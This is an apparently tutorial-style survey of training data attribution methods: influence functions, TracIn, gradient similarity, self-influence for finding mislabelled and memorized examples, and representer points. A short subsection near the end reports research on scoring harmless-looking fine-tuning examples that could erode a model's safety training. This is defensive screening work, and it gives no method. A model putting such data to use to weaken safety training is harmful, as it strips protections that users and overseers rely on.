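Koh and Liang never compute the Hessian or its inverse. They calculate the vector s = H⁻¹g_q once per query and take its dot product with each training gradient. One way to find s is to start with s = g_q and repeat the update

s ← g_q + s − H_j s

where H_j is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training example. The product H_j s costs about as much as a gradient. When s stops changing on average, Hs = g_q, which is the equation to be solved. The loss must first be scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1, or the updates can diverge. On MNIST, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 updates each.

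Larger networks make this harder. When Garima and colleagues applied a different approximation to all the parameters of their MNIST network, the approximation sometimes failed to converge and gave noisy scores. On CIFAR-10, they calculated influence functions for only the last layer.

### Checkpoints, optimizers and storage

A common shortcut computes a single gradient dot product at the final checkpoint. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) calls this GradDot and the cosine version GradCos. It shows that both approximate the effect of a single step that increases the model's loss on the training data. An ordinary gradient step gives the dot product, and a step of fixed length gives the cosine, up to a factor that is the same for every training example. A Newton step, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian, gives the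 influence function.

The final checkpoint is often a poor choice for TracIn because the gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened. On MNIST, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one. Garima and colleagues recommend using several checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and advise against using ones from the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates. The model also learns different classes at different times, so a single checkpoint can overemphasize some of them.

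TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but many models are trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient. A parameter with consistently large gradients therefore moves less than the raw dot product implies. A more faithful score replaces the training example's gradient with the step Adam would take, which requires saving Adam's running averages along with the parameters.

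Storage is also a problem, because the gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Random projection compresses the gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix with d rows, where d is far smaller than the number of parameters. If the matrix entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/d, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product on average. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the standard deviation of the compressed dot product is 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000 and 0.008 for d = 16,384. With d = 16,384, each compressed gradient takes up 64 kilobytes.

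For a fully connected layer there is also an exact shortcut. Let x be the layer's input, and let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient dot product of two examples is then

(e₁·e₂) × (x₁·x₂)

For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, computing gradient similarity as the product of an error term and a similarity of inputs takes about 3,000 multiplications instead of two million. Representer values have the same form.

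### Dot product or cosine

An example that the model fits badly usually has a long gradient. In Koh and Liang's classifier of 1s and 7s, the gradient is, up to sign, the image multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the labelled answer. This factor is 0.01 for an image with p = 0.99 and 0.9 for one with p = 0.1. If the two images are otherwise alike, the badly fitted one therefore has 90 times as much influence on every query, as measured by dot product.

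Misclassified training examples can thus appear at the top of the list for many unrelated queries. Garima and colleagues removed them before reading the lists for ImageNet and for DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. In the cleaned list, the top opponents for an entry on the Spanish politician Manuel Azaña were entries on three artists: a poet and a pop singer who were also politicians, and a musician whose father was one. Such entries teach the model to associate political words with the class "artist".

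Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient length but discards information about how much the example changed the model. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A training example with a gradient of length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.6 has a dot product of 0.006, while one with length 5 and a cosine of 0.3 has a dot product of 1.5. The cosine ranks the first example higher, although a step on the second would lower the query's loss 250 times as much. Koh and Liang saw a similar error when they left the factor 1 − p out of their formula. Many training images that should have had almost no influence then received high scores.

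The dot product is better for estimating the effect of particular training steps, but the cosine keeps outliers from dominating the results when the goal is to find data that push the model in the same direction as the query. Checking both helps, because an example that ranks high only by dot product may simply have a large gradient.

### Which layers to use

Restricting the calculation to the last layer saves time and memory, but it can give poor results for text. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to a "cancellation effect", in which many examples push the same parameters in opposite directions, so each gets a large score even though the parameters barely move.

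Bias parameters, which add a constant to a neuron's output, are an extreme case. Suppose each training example has a feature that no other example shares, so the model can learn each label through a separate weight, while all the examples share a single bias. If the examples' gradients for the bias cancel, the bias stays at zero and has no effect on the predictions, but those gradients still contribute to every influence score.

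Yeh and colleagues measured cancellation by dividing the total gradient strength for a set of parameters by the distance the parameters moved. In a small news classifier, the ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. The network had only 102 biases among about 21,000 parameters outside the word embeddings, but leaving the biases out clearly improved the scores. Later layers also had more cancellation than early ones. The average cosine between the gradients of two examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last, so later layers distinguish less between examples.

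TracIn-WE uses only the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. The gradient for a word is nonzero only if the word occurs in the text, so the score is a sum over the words that two texts share. The gradients also pass through all the higher layers, so the score depends on context as well as word overlap. For example, "not" contributed 0.34 for two sentence pairs in which it negated a verb and the correct answer was the same, but −0.05 where it was part of "not only … but". Texts that share no ordinary words can still be compared through the special markers at their beginning and end.

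To test the scores, Yeh and colleagues removed the top proponents or opponents of a query, retrained the model and measured the change in its output for the correct class. Removing proponents should lower this output, and removing opponents should raise it. The table gives this change averaged over different numbers of removed examples, first for proponents and then for opponents. The word-overlap baseline multiplies a standard measure of shared words by the similarity of the two examples' errors.

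| Task and model | TracIn, last layer | TracIn, word embeddings | Word-overlap baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013 / +0.023 | −0.100 / +0.149 | −0.067 / +0.063 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.021 / +0.028 | −0.166 / +0.130 | −0.090 / +0.072 |
| Logical relation of two sentences, BERT | +0.006 / +0.026 | −0.198 / +0.169 | −0.004 / +0.005 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | +0.001 / +0.003 | −0.030 / +0.033 | −0.001 / +0.006 |

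On the first two tasks, removing ten examples chosen using word-embedding gradients had more effect than removing a hundred chosen using last-layer gradients. The word-matching baseline also beat the last layer on these tasks, so part of the gain probably comes from matching words. The baseline failed on the third task, where a single negation can change the answer, while the embedding gradients still worked well. All these models are classifiers with a single output score. Yeh and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for models that generate text, or when only the last layer is fine-tuned.

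### What gradient similarity responds to in language models

High gradient similarity shows that two examples push the parameters in similar directions, but it doesn't show which shared property is responsible. *LESS* (2024) introduced a method that uses gradient similarity to choose instruction-tuning data, which consists of requests paired with good answers. The method computes the cosine between each candidate's gradient and the gradients of a few examples of the target task, combines the results over several checkpoints, and keeps the top 5% of candidates.

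Models trained on the 5% of data that LESS selects scored 2 to 5 points higher than models trained on a random 5%, and often beat models trained on the full dataset. The paper also claims that LESS selects examples that need the same kind of reasoning as the target task, while simpler methods pick examples on similar topics. It bases this claim on a qualitative look at the selected examples. In most datasets, though, examples that need the same kind of reasoning usually also have the same form of answer, and vice versa.

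*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, published in September 2026, separates the two. Its experiment takes five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code. It rewrites the questions of each benchmark in seven answer formats:

- two binary formats, True/False and Yes/No
- four multiple-choice formats, with options labelled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d
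- one structured format, JSON, a standard notation for data

Two of the resulting 35 datasets can share a task but not a format, or a format but not a task. The study computes the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 examples from each dataset. It then averages the cosine similarity between gradients over all pairs of examples from two datasets. The gradients exclude the word embeddings so that shared answer words can't produce the similarity directly.

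Raw average cosines are hard to compare because gradients vary more within some datasets than within others. The study therefore divides the average cosine between two datasets by the square root of the product of the average cosines within each. If the average cosine is 0.25 within each dataset and 0.1 between them, the corrected value is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

Datasets with the same answer format but different tasks had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Datasets with the same task but formats from different groups had a corrected cosine of about 0, as low as datasets that shared neither task nor format. The pattern held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from early pretraining to the end of post-training.

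The study also examined the data that LESS selected for three targets from a pool of about 270,000 examples. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, answers with only a single option letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, a set of reasoning problems, worked-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common. For TyDiQA, which asks for brief answers, short answers were 1.9 times as common.

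Option letters are exactly the right format for MMLU, but they made up only 0.9% of the pool. They therefore account for just 3.3% of the MMLU selection, even though LESS selected them at a higher rate than other examples. The larger change is that LESS mostly avoided long answers, which fell from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection.

These results seriously weaken the claim that gradients identify reasoning skills, but don't settle the question. All seven formats in the controlled experiment have short answers, and the loss covers only the answer. The reasoning behind a one-letter answer can therefore have little effect on the gradient. The experiment doesn't test whether the gradients of two long worked solutions align because the solutions use the same method. Averaging over all pairs in two datasets can also hide similarities between particular questions. According to the study,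 data in the target's format often do improve benchmark results, so its findings are compatible with the gains that LESS reported.

An earlier experiment by Isonuma and Titov suggests the opposite. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 language model on four small datasets at once, and used another set of questions as the query. In one version, the query task was to give the number that comes after a given number, with answers in digits. The training tasks were to give either the next number or the length of a word, with answers in digits or in words. The table shows each dataset's influence, rescaled so that each column has a mean of 0 and the same spread.

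| Training dataset | Retraining without it | Gradient cosine | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, same format | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Same task, other format | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Other task, same format | −1.06 | −1.64 | −1.08 |
| Other task, other format | −0.89 | 0.07 | −0.58 |

Both gradient scores ranked the two datasets with the right task above the two with the wrong one, as retraining did. This result differs from the 2026 study's, likely in part because the formats were much more alike. Digits and number words are both brief free answers, and the 2026 study found that similar formats, such as options labelled A–D and 1–4, align well. Format therefore seems to dominate the scores when answers differ greatly in structure, but the scores can still reflect the task when the structures are closer.

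#### Making the scores less sensitive to wording

Even small changes in wording can affect which data a gradient method selects. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (October 2026), Gu, Pang and Shen wrote five versions of the target examples that differed only in minor wording or layout, and used each version to select the top 5% of the training data. They measured agreement between selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

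For LESS, the average similarity over five benchmarks was 48% with Llama 2 7B and 40% with Qwen3 4B. Two selections of the same size with a similarity of 48% share about 65% of their examples. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, the similarity for Llama was only 23%, so more than 60% of the selected examples changed with the wording of the instructions.

Gu and colleagues' method, CIGA, looks for a layer whose gradients are large but vary little between versions of the same example. It scores each layer by

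(average gradient size) − 0.7 × (variation between versions)

after putting both terms on a common scale. It then uses only the best layer, at one checkpoint and with gradients adjusted for Adam. Finally, it combines the resulting ranking with one based on the similarity of the texts' meaning, as measured by a separate embedding model.

CIGA raised the average Jaccard similarity to 58% for Llama and 49% for Qwen. Most of the gain came from the choice of layer, since the gradient ranking alone reached 56% and 47%. But LESS was more consistent on TyDiQA with Qwen, at 63% compared with 50% for CIGA. On one GPU, CIGA took 21.4 hours and LESS took 74.1, mainly because CIGA used one checkpoint instead of four.

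The improvements in the trained models were smaller. Averaged over the benchmarks, training on CIGA's selection beat training on a random selection by 2.1 points for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen. LESS gained about 0.6 or 0.7 points, well below the 2 to 5 points in its original evaluation. On school mathematics with Llama, selecting by text similarity alone beat both methods.

The best layers for CIGA were always near the middle of the network, whereas Yeh and colleagues got their best results from the first layer. The two studies used different kinds of models and different criteria. A score based on shared words can work well for predicting the effect of deleting examples from a text classifier, but it is likely to change if the query's wording does. Middle layers reduce this sensitivity, but with CIGA on Llama, about a quarter of the selected examples still changed from one wording to another.

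## Using self-influence to find mislabelled, unusual and memorized examples

Gradient similarity requires a query, and its results depend on that query. Self-influence avoids this choice by using each training example as its own query. This produces a single ranking of the training set, with an example ranked higher the more the model's prediction for it depends on its presence in the training set.

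With TracIn, the procedure has four steps:

1. Save several checkpoints during training.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the loss gradient of every training example and square its length.
3. Multiply each squared length by the learning rate and add up the results for each example.
4. Sort the examples from the highest total to the lowest and check the top of the list by hand.

Steps 2 and 3 are TracIn's checkpoint formula with the same example in both places:

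self-influence of z = η_1 ‖∇L(z, θ_1)‖² + … + η_k ‖∇L(z, θ_k)‖²

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. Influence functions give (1/n) g_z·H⁻¹g_z instead.

### Why a wrong label raises the score

The final layer of a classifier shows the effect most simply. Its gradient dot product is the product of an error term and a similarity of inputs, so for one example with itself it becomes

‖p − y‖² × ‖x‖²

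where x is the input to the final layer, p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class.

Suppose a two-class model gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "antelope". If the label is "antelope", the error is (−0.05, 0.05) and its squared length is 0.005. If the label is "elephant", the error is (0.95, −0.95) and its squared length is 1.805, so the wrong label multiplies the score by 361.

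This gap closes as the model memorizes the wrong label. Once the model gives "elephant" a probability of 0.99, the squared error is only 0.0002, and the mislabelled photograph looks like any other well-learned image. Summing self-influence over several checkpoints includes the earlier stage, when the model still gave the wrong label a low probability.

The final-layer score can be computed from the model's outputs and the layer's inputs, without calculating gradients. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend self-influence over simpler signals such as the loss, because it reflects how the model learned an example relative to the rest of the data. For final-layer scores, the advantage over the loss is probably small, since both depend mainly on the probability of the labelled class. Summing the loss over the same checkpoints takes little compute and provides a baseline for comparison.

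### The mislabelling benchmark

Researchers usually test self-influence by deliberately mislabelling some training examples and counting how many rank near the top by self-influence. Garima and colleagues first trained a model on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They then changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class that this model rated highest, to imitate human mistakes. A ResNet-56, an image network with 56 layers, reached 87.0% test accuracy when trained on the altered labels, compared with 93.4% on the original ones.

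TracIn placed more than 80% of the changed labels in the first 20% of its ranking. The first 10,000 images contained over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in a random order. Influence functions and the weights from the representer method each found less than 50% of the errors in the first 20% of their rankings. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods. Weighting all checkpoints equally worked about as well as weighting them by learning rate.

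The comparison has two limitations besides the artificial errors. All three methods used only the last layer, because the Hessian of the whole network required too much computation. TracIn also used checkpoints from throughout training, while the other two methods used only the finished model. That model fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it had memorized nearly all the wrong ones, and the final gradients of the mislabelled examples were mostly small. Part of TracIn's lead may therefore come from the earlier checkpoints rather than its formula. Garima and colleagues also applied TracIn and influence functions to all the parameters of an MNIST model. TracIn again found more errors, though the influence function estimates were noisy.

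Newer methods have barely improved on TracIn in this kind of test. *f-INE* (2025) proposes an influence estimate that allows for randomness in training, and tests it on MNIST with 20% of the labels changed at random. On average it did 0.05% better than TracIn, 3.83% better than influence functions and 13.85% better than TRAK, which uses randomly projected gradients. *Integrated Influence* (2025) used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels changed. It measured the probability that a mislabelled image ranks above a correctly labelled one, and all the methods it compared scored about the same. The benchmark can show that a method misses obvious errors, but it is not much help in choosing among methods that find them.

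Some published results also use information that nobody has when cleaning real data. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divides each self-influence score by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training examples. Using the top 10 worked best for one image network and the top 100 for another. Finding the best number directly requires known errors to test on.

#### Rare errors and errors that agree

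The kind of error matters more than the choice of method. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compares self-influence with three scores that measure a training example's influence on a separate validation set, using last-layer TracIn throughout, on three image and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was best at finding labels changed uniformly at random, but did worse when errors were rare and much worse when they affected only one class.

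Mislabelled examples are harder to find when they are rare. Suppose that every mislabelled example scores above some threshold, and so do 3% of the correctly labelled ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 79% of the examples above the threshold are errors. If only 1% are wrong, that share falls to about 25%, and a reviewer will spend most of the time on correct labels.

Myrtakis and colleagues attribute the drop when only one class is affected to the smaller number of errors. Another likely reason is that the mislabelled examples all came from one class and were all given the same wrong label, so training on each one makes the model somewhat more likely to predict that label for the others.

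Agreement between examples may also explain why self-influence missed a different kind of fault. Myrtakis and colleagues added images from one dataset to another, such as pictures of clothing to a set of handwritten digits, and gave all the added images one of the existing labels. The models learned to classify the added images with 100% accuracy, and none of the four scores separated them from the normal images. Self-influence marks an example that the rest of the data doesn't support, so it can miss a group of similar unusual examples that support one another.

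Summing over checkpoints can also hide a signal. In the tabular datasets, Myrtakis and colleagues made one class artificially rare and tested whether self-influence could be used to find it. The summed scores revealed the rare class only in a dataset with two classes. On one of the datasets with more classes, self-influence from the first pass through the data was enough to identify every rare example. Checking the scores for each checkpoint before summing them takes no extra computation.

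### Stability across training runs and architectures

A ranking is of little use for cleaning data if it changes with the random seed. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) tested how stable self-influence rankings are for language models. Their main dataset was Natural Questions, which pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia passages and short answers. They fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long texts, and computed self-influence with a version of influence functions that approximates the Hessian by its directions of largest curvature. They then compared the rankings before and after changing one aspect of the set-up.

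| Change between the two models | Last layers: overlap of top 10% / rank correlation | All layers: overlap of top 10% / rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds and batch size | 88% / 0.93 | 78% / 0.80 |
| Size, from 220 to 770 million parameters | 42% / 0.43 | 68% / 0.62 |
| Type of attention | 42% / 0.29 | 60% / 0.59 |

Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top tenth. Self-influence is much more stable across seeds than influence on other examples, for which an earlier study found overlaps of at most 33% and rank correlations below 0.07. TracIn gave similar results to influence functions, with an 87% overlap for the last layers.

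Self-influence scores vary more with the model's architecture than with the random seed. Scores are least consistent across architectures when they are computed from the layers that work best across seeds. Bejan and colleagues therefore advise caution in transferring scores between models of different capacity, since a small model's ranking may not identify the examples that are unusual for a larger one.

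Stability also depends on the data. On Paracrawl, a collection of 100 million German-English sentence pairs taken from the web, two runs of the same translation model shared only 41 to 65% of their top tenth of examples by self-influence, depending on the method and layers used. Bejan and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Paracrawl is noise, so which bad examples reach the top tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

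### Natural errors can rank low

A stable self-influence ranking can still miss the labelling errors that people make. Bejan and colleagues used 205 examples from Natural Questions that human experts had rated as correct, debatable or wrong. None of the examples with wrong labels appeared in the top 20% of the self-influence ranking, and most had low or medium scores.

The sample is small. About 16% of the dataset's annotations are wrong, so the sample would contain around 33 wrong examples, and only some of these would have a wrong label rather than a wrong passage. But if 20 had wrong labels and were ranked at random, the chance that none would be in the top fifth is about 1%.

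Bejan and colleagues shuffled the labels of 10% of the dataset. Ranking the examples by last-layer scores put 94% of these artificial errors in the top 30%, but only 29% in the top 20%, where a random ranking would put about 20%. The researchers suspect that other outliers already in the data ranked higher.

Natural errors may be harder to find because they are more believable. Shuffling gives a question an unrelated answer, which contradicts everything else the model learns. A human annotator is more likely to choose an answer that sounds right but that the passage doesn't support, and may make the same mistake many times. The planted labels in the CIFAR-10 test were meant to be plausible, but each one still contradicted thousands of correctly labelled photographs.

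### What else scores high

Examples with the highest self-influence are not all mislabelled. In the unaltered MNIST data, Zhu and Cangelosi found that some of the top-ranked digits were labelled "3" but looked more like badly written 8s. A reviewer might reasonably keep or discard them. Garima and colleagues trained a network to predict California house prices and found the highest self-influence in densely populated areas, where they consider memorization reasonable. Bejan and colleagues list mislabelled, ambiguous, out-of-place and difficult examples as possible causes of a high score.

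This ambiguity arises because a photograph of a rare breed and a mislabelled photograph of a common one both lack support from the rest of the data. According to the long-tail theory, a model needs the rare examples. In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, removing memorized images reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, so automatically deleting the highest-scoring examples may harm the model.

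Bejan and colleagues tried such deletions on several language datasets, retraining the model each time. F1 measures word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. BLEU measures the overlap of word sequences between the model's output and a reference text, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Test data | All data | After deleting the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Same source | F1 63.97 | 63.06 (10% deleted) |
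| TriviaQA, quiz questions | Same source | F1 80.17 | 79.72 (2%), 76.96 (10%) |
| Toxic and other Wikipedia comments | Same source | Accuracy 92.61% | 93.15% (5%) |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | F1 20.55 | 23.52 (5%), 21.85 (10%) |
| Toxic and other Wikipedia comments | Comments from elsewhere | Accuracy 95.28% | 95.42% (10%) |
| Paracrawl | News translation | BLEU 21.36 | 30.45 (90%) |

Deleting the examples with the highest self-influence hurt performance on TriviaQA. Quiz enthusiasts wrote its questions carefully, so those examples were probably hard rather than wrong. Deletion helped enormously on Paracrawl. The other gains were small, and they are slightly overstated because the study reports the best result from three choices of layers.

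The results were better when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Bejan and colleagues suggest that when training and test data share systematic errors, learning those errors raises the test score, which hides the benefit of cleaning. The Paracrawl result also benefited from self-influence scores produced by a model trained on a cleaner dataset. If a corpus is mostly noise, scores from a model trained on that corpus might not mark the noise as unusual.

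Bejan and colleagues also tested an alternative to deleting examples. They sorted the data into 5 to 25 groups by self-influence and let an algorithm decide during training which group to draw from, favouring groups that had recently helped the model learn. With 25 groups, this raised the Paracrawl score to 31.38. On Natural Questions, ten groups gave an F1 of 64.33, slightly above the result with all the data. This approach avoids choosing a cut-off in advance, but it still requires a trained model to compute the self-influence scores before training starts again.

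#### Checking against trusted data

The sign of an example's influence on other data can help separate harmful examples from useful ones. A rare but correctly labelled photograph should improve the model's predictions on similar images, while a mislabelled one should make them worse. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes methods of this kind, based on the assumption that mislabelled examples have large gradients pointing away from those of normal data. The methods score each training example against a reference set and treat the examples with the most negative scores as the most suspicious.

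*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses the test examples that the model misclassified as queries. Most of the deliberately changed labels in MNIST scored as harmful, and the changed labels in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, also tended to score as more harmful than the rest.

Validation-based scores require a set of trusted labels, and this extra information doesn't guarantee better results. In the comparison by Myrtakis and colleagues, self-influence beat all three validation-based scores at finding randomly changed labels. Summing an example's influence over the validation set did worst, because positive and negative values cancelled out.

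#### Scoring uncertainty instead of loss

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, propose to leave labels out of the score. They ask how much more uncertain the model would be about a query if a group of training examples were missing. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, in units called nats. For a normally distributed prediction, the information lost is

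½ ln(variance without the examples / variance with them)

A trained network gives a single output and no variance, so Tailor and colleagues approximate it with a linear model around its trained parameters. They describe each example by the gradient of the model's output, whereas self-influence uses the gradient of the loss. Only the loss depends directly on the label, so a photograph of an antelope gets the same score whether it is labelled "antelope" or "elephant", except for any effect the label had on the network during training.

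When the query is the training example itself, the formula simplifies to

½ ln(1 + v/σ²)

where v is the variance that all the other examples leave at that input, and σ² is the assumed noise in the labels. An unusual photograph has a large v and scores high. A mislabelled photograph of a common animal has a small v and scores low.

The uncertainty score is higher for unusual inputs but not for surprising labels, so it is suited to deciding which examples to keep but can't find labelling errors. An example with high self-influence and a low uncertainty score would be a good candidate for a wrong label, though the experiments by Tailor and colleagues concern other uses.

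One of those experiments selected small training sets from CIFAR-10. With 500 images, a variant of the method that measures the information gained from a group reached 35.3% test accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random selection and 23.2% for one form of influence functions. Much of the shortfall of the influence-based methods came from choosing classes unevenly, but the variant stayed ahead after a correction for this. The original score, based on information lost, did much worse than the variant.

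### Low scores for well-memorized examples

Copies lower the uncertainty score as well. Suppose the variance at some input is 9 without any relevant training example, and the noise variance is 1. A photograph with no copy scores ½ ln 10, or about 1.15 nats. If the training set already holds an identical photograph, the remaining variance is 0.9 and the score falls to about 0.32 nats. Removing both copies would lose 1.47 nats. Scoring whole groups solves the problem, but it requires knowing which examples belong together.

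The same effect makes self-influence an unreliable measure of memorization. Meeus and colleagues tested this with their 1,000 fine-tuned copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B. Of the 1,500 records from Natural Questions, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 original records and four variants of each, and each variant had one randomly chosen answer token replaced.

Each model was trained on a random half of the records, so a model that was not trained on a given version had on average been trained on two of the other four. To measure memorization more directly, Meeus and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model each question and compared its answer with the true one using BLEU, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

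| Average over records | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU of the generated answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had much lower self-influence than the unique records, but the model reproduced them about five times as well. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" comes from, it repeated several phrases of the training answer almost word for word, though it gave the wrong inventor and date. Its answers for unique records rarely resembled the training text.

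Someone using self-influence to find texts that a model might leak would therefore rank these records in the wrong order. This matters for privacy because, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, memorization can help attackers extract training data or work out whether a text was part of it. The gradient version of self-influence probably has the same weakness, because a model learns a frequently repeated text early and the text's gradient stays small after that.

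#### Comparing the two largest influences

The last row of the table gives the "Top-1 Influence Margin", which Meeus and colleagues propose as a better sign of near-duplicates. For a target record x, it is

(largest influence of any training record on x) / (second-largest influence on x)

The largest influence on a unique record is normally its own, by far. A near-duplicate has almost as much influence on the record as the record itself, which brings the ratio of self-influence to the next-largest influence down towards 1. This ratio separated unique records from those with near-duplicates more clearly than self-influence did.

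To check this on real data, Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers using 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, without adding any duplicates. They looked for the smallest ratios only among images with above-median self-influence, because an image that nothing influences much could also have a ratio near 1. The image with the smallest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another photograph's influence on it was 0.6681. The two were visibly near-duplicates, and so were the pairs for the next five images.

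The check shows that a very low ratio can point to real near-duplicates, but it covers only six pairs that the researchers judged by eye. It doesn't show how many near-duplicates the ratio would miss. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires the influence of every training record on the target. For most datasets, it takes less compute to start with a direct search for similar texts or images.

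### Screening fine-tuning data for safety

Researchers have also used self-influence to flag harmless-looking fine-tuning examples that could weaken a model's safety training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested one such score on six combinations of model and dataset. The measured harm did not fall steadily from the examples ranked riskiest to those ranked safest in any of the six. Their own score, which depends on the direction in which an example moves the parameters, ordered the risk correctly in 10 of 12 tests. None of the other methods they compared did so in more than one of six.

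## Representer points: dividing an output among the training examples

Self-influence gives a single ranking of the training set, regardless of which output is being explained. Representer values break down one output of a trained model, such as the antelope score of one photograph, into a sum with one term per training example.

The method builds on the representer theorem, which Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola proved in a general form in 2001. If a linear or kernel model minimizes a loss plus a penalty on its norm, its output on any input is a weighted sum of similarities between that input and the training examples. The theorem does not cover neural networks, because they are not linear in their parameters and training rarely finds a true minimum. Yeh and colleagues avoid both problems by analyzing only the final layer, which is linear, and requiring only that the gradient there be zero.

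### The theorem and its proof

Let f_i be the features of training example i, meaning the numbers that enter the final layer. This layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W to give one score per class, s_i = W f_i. Training minimizes

(1/n) × (L_1 + … + L_n) + λ‖W‖²

where L_i is the loss on example i, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The proof has four steps:

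1. At a stationary point the gradient with respect to W is zero, so (1/n) × (sum over i of ∂L_i/∂W) + 2λW = 0.
2. Solving for W gives W = −(1/(2λn)) × (sum over i of ∂L_i/∂W).
3. W affects the loss on example i only through the scores s_i. By the chain rule, ∂L_i/∂W = (∂L_i/∂s_i) f_iᵀ.
4. Define the weight α_i = −(1/(2λn)) ∂L_i/∂s_i. Then W is the sum of all the α_i f_iᵀ, and multiplying it by the features f_q of a query gives the result:

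s_q = α_1 (f_1·f_q) + … + α_n (f_n·f_q)

Each term on the right is a representer value, with one entry per class. The proof requires no assumptions about the lower layers, so the network can have any depth. If the final layer has bias parameters, appending a constant 1 to the features makes the biases a column of W, and the penalty must then apply to them too.

The theorem divides the class scores among the training examples, but not the loss. Garima and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to use representer values to explain the loss on a query, whereas TracIn and influence functions can explain either. Cross-entropy is not linear in the scores, so a sum of contributions to the scores does not give a sum of contributions to the loss.

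### Weight times similarity

A training example needs both a large weight and features similar to those of the query to have a large representer value. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is p_i − y_i, the predicted probabilities minus the label, as in the final-layer formula for self-influence. The weight is therefore

α_i = (y_i − p_i)/(2λn)

It is positive for the labelled class and negative for every other class, and it shrinks towards zero as the model fits the example.

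Suppose that n is 50,000 and λ is 0.001, so 2λn = 100. A training photograph labelled "elephant" also shows an antelope, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.7 for "elephant" and 0.3 for "antelope". The photograph's weight is 0.003 for "elephant" and −0.003 for "antelope". If the dot product of its features with those of the query is 200, it adds 0.6 to the query's elephant score and subtracts 0.6 from its antelope score. A correctly labelled antelope photograph to which the model gives a probability of 0.98 for "antelope" has a weight of 0.0002 for that class. With the same dot product, it adds 0.04 to the antelope score, so it takes fifteen such photographs to offset the first one's effect on that score.

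In many image networks the features cannot be negative, because the preceding layer replaces negative values with zero. The dot product of two such feature vectors cannot be negative either, so the label alone determines the sign of a representer value. Every training image labelled "antelope" raises the antelope score or leaves it unchanged, and every other image lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Koh and Liang saw the same pattern with handwritten digits when they left out the inverse Hessian. In such a network, only the size of a representer value helps to pick out particular images beyond what their labels already show.

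### Applying the theorem to a finished model

Most trained models do not meet the condition of the theorem, since their developers used no penalty on the final layer or stopped before the gradient reached zero. Retraining with the penalty could produce a model that behaves differently. Yeh and colleagues instead keep the lower layers fixed and refit the final layer to imitate the original model:

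1. Run the original model on all the training examples and save their features and output probabilities.
2. Starting from the original W, minimize the cross-entropy between the original probabilities and the new ones, plus λ‖W‖². This problem is convex, so it has no false minima.
3. Continue with a precise solver until the gradient is almost zero. Yeh and colleagues suggest gradient descent with a line search, which tunes the size of each step, or L-BFGS, which also uses estimates of curvature.
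4. Compute the weight of each training example from the formula below.
5. For each query, multiply the weights by the dot products of the features, and sort the results for the class of interest.

The refit replaces the label with the original model's probabilities, so the weights become

α_i = (original probabilities − refitted probabilities)/(2λn)

Labels now matter only through what the original model learned from them. The penalty usually makes the refitted model a little less confident, which gives each example a positive weight for the class the original model predicted. If the original model never fitted an example's wrong label, the refit treats the example as a member of the class the model predicted instead.

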